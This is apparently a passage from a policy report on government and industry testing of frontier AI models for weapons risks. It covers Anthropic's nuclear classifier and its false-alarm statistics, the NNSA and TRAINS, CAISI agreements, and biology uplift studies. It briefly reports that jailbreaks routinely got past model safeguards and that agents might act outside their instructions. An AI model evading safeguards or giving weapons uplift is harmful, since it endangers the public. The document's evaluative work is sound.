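These counts are reconstructed and may be off by a few. Even so, the most impressive of the three findings, that there were no false alarms, probably rests on only 80 to 90 prompts.

If the classifier's true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance that it passes 85 independent harmless prompts without a mistake is (1 − *p*)<sup>85</sup>. Statisticians commonly ask how large *p* could be before that chance fell to one in twenty, which here is about 3.5%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials, also gives about 3.5% (3 ÷ 85).

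So the test is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 3.5%. At 3.5%, a million harmless conversations like the test prompts would produce 35,000 false alarms. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. A test of this size can support the claim that such mistakes are uncommon, but not that they never happen. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

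The difference matters because dangerous conversations are rare. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 came from a person who wanted help with a weapon, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and a classifier that caught 94.8% of them would flag about 95. With a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, it would also flag about 35,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 370 would be correct. With a rate of 0.01%, it would flag about 100 harmless conversations, and nearly half of the flags would be correct. Staff could comfortably handle the flags at the lower rate but would struggle at the higher one, and they cannot determine from the published test which rate to expect.

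Overall accuracy is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored about 73% on this test, and one that flagged none would be useless but 99.99% accurate on the imaginary traffic above.

The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, or about 12 of them. With a sample this small, the underlying miss rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. It could also be higher for people who disguise their intent, as a spy or smuggler presumably would, because Anthropic describes its synthetic prompts as clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. But someone who needs many answers has to ask many questions, which gives the classifier more than one chance to flag them.

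Anthropic refined the classifier over several rounds of testing and did not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. Axios reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts "to train and test" the classifier. If some prompts served both purposes, the published figures overstate its performance.

### What happened on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. The company described real users as "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic prompts.

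After events in the Middle East drew public attention to nuclear weapons, people asked Claude about the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of their conversations as concerning. The synthetic prompts seem not to have prepared it well for this. A fixed test set can't reflect later changes in the news, which can alter what harmless users talk about within hours.

Anthropic dealt with the problem through a later step called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. When the system reviewed the conversations about the Middle East alongside the others, it correctly identified them as discussions of current events. A second check makes a high false-alarm rate more tolerable. If the classifier raised 35,000 false alarms and the second check removed 99% of them, people would have 350 left to review. The 99% is only an illustration, because Anthropic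 has not published a rate for the two steps combined.

The classifier also flagged prompts that Anthropic's own red-teamers were using in routine tests. The red-teamers did not know the classifier was running, so this was a fair blind test of whether the system worked from end to end, and a better one than a demonstration they had prepared for. But the prompts were meant to be alarming, and Anthropic did not say how many the classifier caught or missed. Anthropic also reported no case in which the classifier had found a real person trying to build a weapon.

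The published evidence supports the conclusion that the classifier can pick out obvious cases in live traffic and that another check can correct at least some of its mistakes. Anthropic's statement that the classifier "performed well" on real users goes further, and outsiders have no figures to check it against.

### Do a chatbot's answers matter to a bomb programme?

The announcement revived an argument about whether there was much nuclear risk. In an October 2025 Wired article, *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked whether the company's plan would work. Some critics doubt that chatbots add much to nuclear danger, and others accept that they might but see no way to judge a secret test.

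One reason to doubt that chatbots add much to the nuclear threat is that a bomb programme needs materials and engineering that Claude cannot supply. It needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which states guard closely and only large industrial plants can make. It then needs people and equipment to turn the material into a working device. The case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed a weapon on paper in 1976, supports this objection. Zhang and Henderson quote him rating himself an average or even below-average physics student. If such a student could get that far from public sources, the written knowledge has been within reach for decades, and as far as anyone knows no private group has built a bomb.

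This argument is strong for individuals and small groups but weaker for a government that already has the material and the engineers, because technical advice may be what it still lacks. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy distinguished between the two cases. It had one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a higher one for models that could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs". In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic judged that its models fell short of the higher threshold. But the detailed evidence it published for that judgement concerned biology, so it does little to settle the nuclear question.

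Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticised the British institute's partnership with Dstl, has a background in nuclear safety. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* reports her view that Anthropic's promise is "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is irrelevant.

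Khlaaf is right that a model cannot repeat a classified document it has never seen, and there is no sign that Anthropic trained Claude on any. But a model that is good at combining and explaining scattered sources could plausibly put public facts together in a way that no single document does. Phillips did this with his design, and the journalist Howard Morland did it with his article on the hydrogen bomb. The government tried to suppress both. An uplift study would measure how much a model adds to what a capable person can already find, but neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published one for nuclear weapons.

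The Phillips case weakens Khlaaf's argument, because it shows that a person can reach sensitive results without access to secrets. But it also strengthens the argument about materials, because little happened as a result. The difficulty of getting plutonium is therefore a better reason to think the nuclear risk from chatbots is small than the contents of Claude's training data are.

The classifier could also be of some use even if Claude knew nothing dangerous. It checks what people ask for as well as what they receive, and a person who repeatedly seeks help with a nuclear weapon is worth noticing even if the help is no good. In that case, the classifier's value depends on what Anthropic does after a flag, and the company has said little about that beyond describing the second review.

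The objection to secrecy is the hardest to answer. If the NNSA found little cause for concern, Claude might have lacked the knowledge, its safeguards might have kept it from sharing that knowledge, or the testers might not have drawn out its best performance. These explanations have very different implications for the next model, and the public cannot tell which is correct. The public also would not know if the NNSA found something alarming. The decision to build a classifier is poor evidence of what the tests found, since a company might build one because of a bad result or as a precaution.

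Anthropic answers doubts about the risk mainly by appealing to precaution. It argues that nuclear physics serves both reactors and weapons, and that as models become more capable, someone needs to monitor whether they give users dangerous technical knowledge. It accepts that conversations about nuclear weapons are rare but points to the high stakes. It also warns that an overly cautious model might refuse to help with ordinary nuclear engineering coursework, and presents a precise classifier as a way to avoid this. This is a reasonable case for an inexpensive safeguard, even to someone who thinks today's models add very little.

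Anthropic says the information is too sensitive for a private company to evaluate the risk alone. That explains why the NNSA has to set the questions and mark the answers, but not why nothing about the outcome can be public. UK AISI publishes how models score against experts in chemistry and biology without publishing the questions. The NNSA could in principle state how many tasks it set, whether it tested a reduced-safeguard model and whether successive models had improved. It may have good reasons not to, since even a broad statement about how well a model does on weapons questions could help an adversary decide whether to use it. Without some details of this kind, outsiders have to take the result on trust.

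### Other companies and the 2026 system cards

Anthropic wanted other developers to use the classifier. It called the partnership behind the tool a "blueprint" for them and promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the press reports on them name a company that has adopted the method. Another developer could have adopted it without saying so, since companies do not always describe their filters in detail. But adoption is probably harder than the spokesperson suggested. The software may be simple to copy, but the indicators are controlled and checking the labels takes the NNSA's time. Anthropic described the blueprint as one for developers to use "in partnership with NNSA". A small company,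 or one outside the United States, might not get such a partnership.

Anthropic's system cards became less informative about nuclear testing during 2026. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 has one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risks, in which Anthropic says that it runs no internal evaluations of these risks, relies on the NNSA and does not publish the results. The same card has many pages on biology tests, with scores, thresholds and comparisons with earlier models, but gives readers no such evidence for judging nuclear risks.

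A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, came into force later that month, on 24 February. Its weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas the previous ones also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Those weapons might still fall under another threshold, which concerns AI that can dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. The policy gives "weapons development" as one example of a field where this could be dangerous. For now, though, Anthropic's evaluations for that threshold cover only research on AI.

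The system cards followed the policy. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first under the new rules, has a section on weapons risks headed "chemical and biological". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, lists the same two kinds of weapon in its summary of the company's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on nuclear testing.

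The cards never included the NNSA's results, so the absence of results does not show whether the nuclear tests had stopped. The new thresholds do suggest that Anthropic gives nuclear weapons less weight in its decisions about models than it once did, which is somewhat at odds with its description of them in 2025 as a high-stakes risk that needed watching. However, the company was still concerned about misuse. In July 2026 it was advertising for analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026).

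A more direct reason to wonder about the tests is that in late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The order followed a dispute with the Pentagon, in which Anthropic had refused to allow the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan wrote in a post that Claude was already widely used across the government, including in classified settings, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

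The order did not clearly distinguish between agencies that used Claude for their own work and those that tested whether it was dangerous. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). It is unclear what the review meant for the red-teaming, or whether the NNSA kept access to new Claude models during it. Anthropic had no nuclear tests of its own, so any interruption at the NNSA would have left its new models without a nuclear evaluation.

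## The TRAINS Taskforce and the agreements with AI companies, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, six months after the NNSA began testing Claude, President Biden assigned agencies to test AI models for specific dangers. Within a month, the Commerce Department created the TRAINS Taskforce to bring those agencies together. The agencies needed a developer's consent to test a model before its release, so they relied on voluntary agreements that companies signed with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which became CAISI in June 2025.

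### Who was to test which risk

Biden gave his instructions in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. US AISI was to lead the unclassified tests of companies' models before release, on cyber security, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the ability of a model to cause harm on its own. Biden kept nuclear risk out of its remit and gave it to the Energy Department. Agencies with secret expertise were to run classified tests alongside. He set the deadlines as a number of days from 24 October 2024, which gives these dates:

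| Risk | Who was to act | Task | Deadline | Classified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical, biological, autonomous behaviour | US AISI | Test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 | No |
| Cyber | NSA | Build the capability for rapid, systematic tests | 21 February 2025 | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | Build the same capability, then complete first evaluations | 21 February and 22 April 2025 | Both kinds |
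| Chemical and biological | Energy and Homeland Security departments, with US AISI | Write a roadmap for future tests | 22 May 2025 | Yes |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department | Start a pilot project with staff and facilities for tests | 21 July 2025 | Yes |

The NSA was to measure how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department was to try to develop systems for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. These systems were to have automated questions and an interface for experts to probe a model by hand. The department also had to work out the technical and legal steps for moving models into the systems quickly. Once the NNSA had a model at the right classification level, the department had 30 days to complete an initial evaluation. It was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training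 that might improve their performance.

These instructions are relevant to whether the NNSA could use Restricted Data when it tested Claude. The order to build systems for such tests suggests that in October 2024 the NNSA either lacked them or had only a temporary arrangement. The department also had to report to the president every year and recommend any action needed to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data. The White House was evidently considering the possibility that a commercial model could produce information that is secret by law.

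Classified chemical and biological testing was further behind. Biden asked for a plan and a pilot project, and he told the Department of Homeland Security to help assess whether proposed tests were feasible. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and if a secret government laboratory studied how a model could help make one, another country might suspect the laboratory of trying to make one.

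Agencies had 30 days to share the results of a completed evaluation with US AISI, as far as classification rules allowed. US AISI was also the main channel for telling a developer that its model could significantly harm public safety. Its staff might therefore have to warn a company about a danger without being able to discuss the details.

Biden had less than three months left in office, so every deadline in the table fell under his successor. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, pointed out that Donald Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. Trump soon rescinded the 2023 executive order in which Biden had called for the memorandum, but left the memorandum in force for another 16 months. It is unclear how closely the agencies followed it in that time. Their reports went to the White House, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA met its deadline or anyone wrote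 the chemical and biological roadmap.

Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The new memorandum mainly aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI, and its public text does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological risks. Trump gave the defence secretary, the NSA director and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. He also promised a classified annex within 90 days, which may assign responsibility for those risks.

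In a provision that may affect companies in Anthropic's position, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies. He let agencies make exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so an agency could stop using a company's model for its own work but still test it for dangers. Trump's February order against Anthropic had not clearly made this distinction.

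### The taskforce announced in November 2024

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced TRAINS on 20 November 2024 as a way to carry out the October memorandum. US AISI chaired the taskforce. The founding members from the Defense Department included the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI in the armed forces. Those from the Homeland Security Department included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, also joined.

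The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories to the taskforce. Its copy of NIST's announcement lists Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design and maintain American nuclear weapons, so the taskforce had access to the people who know most about them, though those people did not necessarily take part. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, the head of its investment in generative AI, according to PNNL (2024). Both had relevant experience of AI, but neither was introduced as a weapons specialist.

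TRAINS was to cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Biden had not assigned tests for conventional military capabilities in his October instructions, so the taskforce's list was somewhat broader. Members promised to contribute experts, technical infrastructure and other resources. They would develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

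TRAINS is in effect a committee of experts from different agencies. The announcement gave it no budget, laboratory or staff of its own, and no power to demand a model or delay a release. Its future was also in doubt from the start. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that Trump, who had just won the election, wanted to repeal the executive order behind US AISI.

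### The first agreements and the two public reports

US AISI could already get models under memoranda of understanding that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed on 29 August 2024. These set out how it would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first agreements of their kind between the US government and industry. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and US AISI planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the agreements were not legally binding.

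Access before release gives a developer time to fix problems. Access after release is also useful, because users often find ways to get more out of a model than testers could in a few weeks, and the developer may have changed the model since the test.

The American and British institutes used their early access for two joint evaluations in late 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published on 19 November, reports tests of biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed on 18 December and covers the same subjects except safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with several others. The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

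| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges solved | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| US: average improvement made to other AI models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Many of the differences are small. With 40 hacking challenges, the gap between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge. The o1 score of 45% also depends on the scoring method. The testers gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. When they averaged over single attempts instead, o1 solved 35% and the best comparison model 30%, so o1's lead fell from ten percentage points to five. Still, o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had solved.

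The published scores for o1 on UK AISI's "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks conflict. The summary gives o1 36% and the best comparison model 46%, but in the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give 46% for both. It is therefore unclear whether o1 was weaker than the best comparison model or level with it.

US AISI tested biology with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks. Claude mostly scored well below human experts, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialised software. o1 scored about the same as the best comparison models and also improved with software tools. UK AISI tested biology too but kept its findings private both times.

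US AISI tested Claude's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Most attempts got past the safeguards. UK AISI had similar results with both public and private jailbreaks.

The two reports contain nothing on nuclear, radiological or chemical weapons. Nuclear results are missing because the October memorandum gave that work to the Energy Department. The NNSA included an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its classified tests at about this time, so the public got detailed scores for Claude's biology and hacking abilities but none for its nuclear knowledge. The lack of chemical results is harder to explain, since chemical weapons were among US AISI's responsibilities.

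Both institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement that either model was safe to release. In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that running the models had cost far less than paying a person to do the same tasks, and that more time and money might have raised the scores. The institutes tested o1 at OpenAI's invitation and had to use the early version it supplied, which had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but a better-prepared version might have done better.

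### From safety institute to CAISI

US AISI lost its original legal basis in January 2025, when Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order. Its absence from the Paris AI summit the following month seemed to confirm that it had lost favour. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration would rename the institute, but that a draft announcement left its duties largely unchanged.

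In June, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety" from the name. The centre stayed inside NIST, according to NIST (2025). According to SSTI, a group that follows innovation policy, the centre's first duties included helping industry write voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators.

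The change went beyond the name but left most of the national security testing in place. CAISI was to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden had given US AISI the same three subjects, but had also wanted its tests to cover discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. Lutnick dropped these and added the study of foreign AI systems, including a search for backdoors (hidden ways into a system), and a duty to resist foreign regulation of American technology that he considered burdensome.

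The next month Trump published his AI Action Plan, which covers innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Under the plan, CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with the developers and with agencies expert in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. It would also examine rival countries' models for vulnerabilities and foreign influence, and help national security agencies build and update their tests. The plan thus gave CAISI a part in coordinating work on nuclear risk, which Lutnick had not listed among his examples.

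### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's orders and the Action Plan. Nextgov took this to mean that the three companies had older deals. NIST was more likely referring to the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had already made public. CAISI did not explain in the announcement which of their terms had changed.

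Like the 2024 agreements, the new ones cover joint research and tests before and after release. NIST gave more detail than before about how the tests work. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The o1 test had already used a model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI supplied a version that lacked some of the protections planned for release.

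NIST said that the agreements allow for testing in classified environments, but it named no model that had been tested in one. Nextgov went further, reporting that the companies' models "will be tested" in such environments. CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, so agencies such as the NSA and the NNSA presumably run the classified ones. The provision for classified testing could save those agencies months of negotiation each time a company has a new model.

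All of this depended on the companies' consent. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued on the day of the announcement that the president had no clear power to force developers to submit models for testing. The most plausible candidate was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Biden had relied on in his 2023 order. Its main parts let the government prioritise its defence contracts, pay for the production of critical goods, and collect information about the country's industrial base. Ball and Frazier found that none of these powers easily covered making a developer hand over an AI model for inspection.

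They thought a voluntary system could work anyway. They proposed that companies let CAISI test models with significant new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, CISA could draw on an existing emergency fund to help local governments, companies and others protect their systems. Companies would have good reason to agree, because none would want to be known for skipping a federal test shortly before its model was used in a wave of attacks. CISA would have to protect what it learned, or companies would stop cooperating.

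The argument about reputation is persuasive for the large developers, which have the most to lose, and all five had signed by then. It is weaker for a company that nobody is watching or one under pressure to release before a competitor. A voluntary test also gives the government no say over what happens after a bad result. The industry group BSA, whose members include large software companies, welcomed the agreements and wanted federal evaluations to stay at CAISI.

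CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, but few are public. Apart from the two joint reports of 2024, most of the detailed results that NIST has released concern Chinese models. NIST's announcements include an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. Based on these releases, probably more than 30 of the first 40 evaluations have no public report.

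Differences in access may explain part of the imbalance. These Chinese models are open, so CAISI can test them and publish what it likes, whereas a company that lends an unreleased model is likely to expect discretion. In June 2026, the White House also told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on advanced models, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026).

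### What TRAINS is known to have done

The best evidence of agencies working together is the o1 evaluation, published four weeks after TRAINS launched. Experts from the NSA and CISA helped US AISI with the cyber tests, and experts from the NIH and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. All four were founding members of TRAINS or parts of founding members. In its account of the Claude evaluation, published the day before the launch, NIST credits only staff of the two institutes.

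The NSA and CISA experts read step-by-step transcripts of how o1 and the comparison models had tackled the hacking challenges, which came from public competitions. They gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were, and on how well the models might do in the real operations that worried them. This was a modest but sensible use of the agencies' knowledge. An NSA expert who knows how attackers work can say whether a competition puzzle resembles their methods without revealing any secrets.

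This help may not have come through TRAINS, since NIST thanked the agencies individually and did not mention the taskforce. Under the October memorandum, agencies also had to coordinate with US AISI, so they might have sent experts without the taskforce.

The public evidence is less specific after 2024. NIST wrote in May 2026 that TRAINS had continued to grow under CAISI, to more than ten agencies, but did not name the new ones. The growth is hard to measure because the founding list included both whole departments and agencies within them, and counting each separately already gives nine or ten members. The statement that evaluators "regularly provide feedback" through TRAINS is firmer evidence of continuing work, and is consistent with a group that comments on tests run by others.

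NIST has not publicly credited the taskforce with any of the benchmarks, risk assessments or red-teaming exercises promised in 2024. Some of that work may well exist in classified form, since its subjects include nuclear weapons and military capabilities. It is also unclear how Trump's June 2026 memorandum affected the taskforce. The memorandum removed the instructions that TRAINS was created to carry out, but CAISI could keep the group going under the Action Plan.

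Some members were still working together in October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies and evaluators whose AI agents might act outside their instructions. The agencies advise testers to limit an agent's access to networks, with a strict list of permitted connections where possible, and to build a way of stopping it quickly. They also recommend reporting incidents to the government. The advice is unclassified and concerns the safety of tests, so it reveals little about what the agencies ask a model in a classified test.

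### The centre's present name and role

By mid-October 2026 CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is the name NIST's website uses. It almost certainly did so because of Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September. A NASA page by Friesen (2024), *What is Super Intelligence?*, updated in November 2026, cites the order as the reason NASA is revising its wording. The NSA's AI Security Center has also become the Super Intelligence Security Center. In this official usage "super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence", so the new names do not imply that the two centres deal only with systems more capable than people.

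The centre's role has barely changed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it still serves as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems, makes voluntary agreements, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. It is also tasked with developing evaluation methods and running assessments with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

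Its other recent work aims to make tests more useful and easier to arrange. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate models that federal agencies might use. It also has a research agreement with OpenMined, which ran the 2024 trial of sealed computing.

In November 2026 the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A shared method would make it easier to compare results from different companies and agencies, including agencies that cannot publish their questions.

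## Chemical and biological tests, 2024 to 2026

Far more is public about chemical and biological tests than about nuclear ones, partly because companies can run them without secret information. Models have outscored people with doctorates on written questions since 2024. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who could use models were no more likely to finish a core set of tasks than novices who had only the internet. Much of the debate over biological risk is about whether written tests or laboratory trials are the better guide to misuse.

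### Four kinds of evidence

Testers rely on four main methods. The table runs from the cheapest to the one closest to real misuse.

| Method | What testers do | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written questions | Compare the model's marks with those of specialists | The model knows the subject and can reason about it | Whether a user would know what to ask or how to use the answer |
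| Scored plans | Ask for full written instructions for an experiment and grade them | The model can put the steps together without leaving out an essential one | Whether a person could carry out the instructions |
| Long tasks with tools | Give the model search, databases and scientific software | The model can do the computer work with little supervision | Everything that happens at the laboratory bench |
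| Laboratory trials | Randomly assign people to work with or without a model | The model changes what people achieve with their hands | What more skilled people or newer models would achieve |

Questions, plans and tool tasks usually measure the model alone, but they can also measure uplift if people attempt them with and without it.

### Written questions

Public question sets are easy to run but omit the most revealing material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 four-option chemistry questions on which guessing scores about 25%. The set excludes information too sensitive for public release, so a high score shows that a model knows the surrounding chemistry, but not whether it knows the most dangerous parts. A developer may also have trained its model on the questions, since anyone can download them.

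UK AISI writes private questions. In May 2024 AISI (2024) published results for five language models already in public use, identified only by code names. Human experts with web search and up to an hour answered the same chemistry and biology questions. According to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, three models did about as well as the experts and one did slightly worse. The fifth gave many incomplete answers. A model called Purple beat the experts on some topics, but all five fell short at writing code for laboratory robots.

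By December 2025, the AI Security Institute was using two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. Its experts scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best model scored 60% higher than the experts in biology, which works out to about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs, such as images of contaminated samples.

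These comparisons have some weaknesses. The institute's experts included people with doctorates and people with equivalent experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy, who may seldom work in a laboratory. AI models graded the troubleshooting answers, and the institute says it is still working on how to check AI graders. It also reports trends without naming models, so readers cannot look up a particular model's results.

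SecureBio, a private biosecurity organisation, tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with the company's biological filters switched off. GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on SecureBio's fixed questions, but its results on longer tasks with tools were less conclusive.

A test cannot distinguish between good models once they all pass it. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined this problem using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real risks, so a shorter, harder test could still be useful.

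### Plans and tools

The AI Security Institute asks models to write protocols, step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and scores them out of ten. Writing a protocol is a harder test than answering a question because one missing step can ruin it. A score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check the scores.

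The institute also tested how much frontier models help people without a scientific background write protocols for a virology procedure. Some participants used the models and others had only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

This figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%. If only 5 in 100 succeeded with the internet alone, the same ratio would raise the rate to about 20%. Because the institute did not publish the two success rates, the practical size of the effect is unclear, though its direction is clear.

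*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on a wider range of computer-based work. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat specialists on several tests. According to Scale AI, the data and testing company that published the study, nearly 90% of participants reported no meaningful difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

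Models helped less on one long virology task, where participants already had a key research paper. Scale thinks having the paper probably left less for a model to add. If so, models help novices partly by finding and explaining the right source.

Long tasks with tools test whether a model can do some of the work itself. As of late 2025, models in the British tests that had web search and biological software could find genetic sequences in online databases from general instructions that didn't specify which ones to look for, but they still struggled to turn the sequences into a complete design. Models have since become much better at other kinds of long tasks.

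### Novices in a laboratory

The most demanding public test took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, which might have blocked some answers.

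Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without written protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. *P* in the table is the probability of a gap in the models' favour at least as large as the one observed if the models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when *P* is below 0.05.

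| Measure | With models | Internet only | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, participants with good attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The result on the core tasks is weak evidence because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, or roughly 31 finishers and 14. Instead, four people finished with models and five without. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

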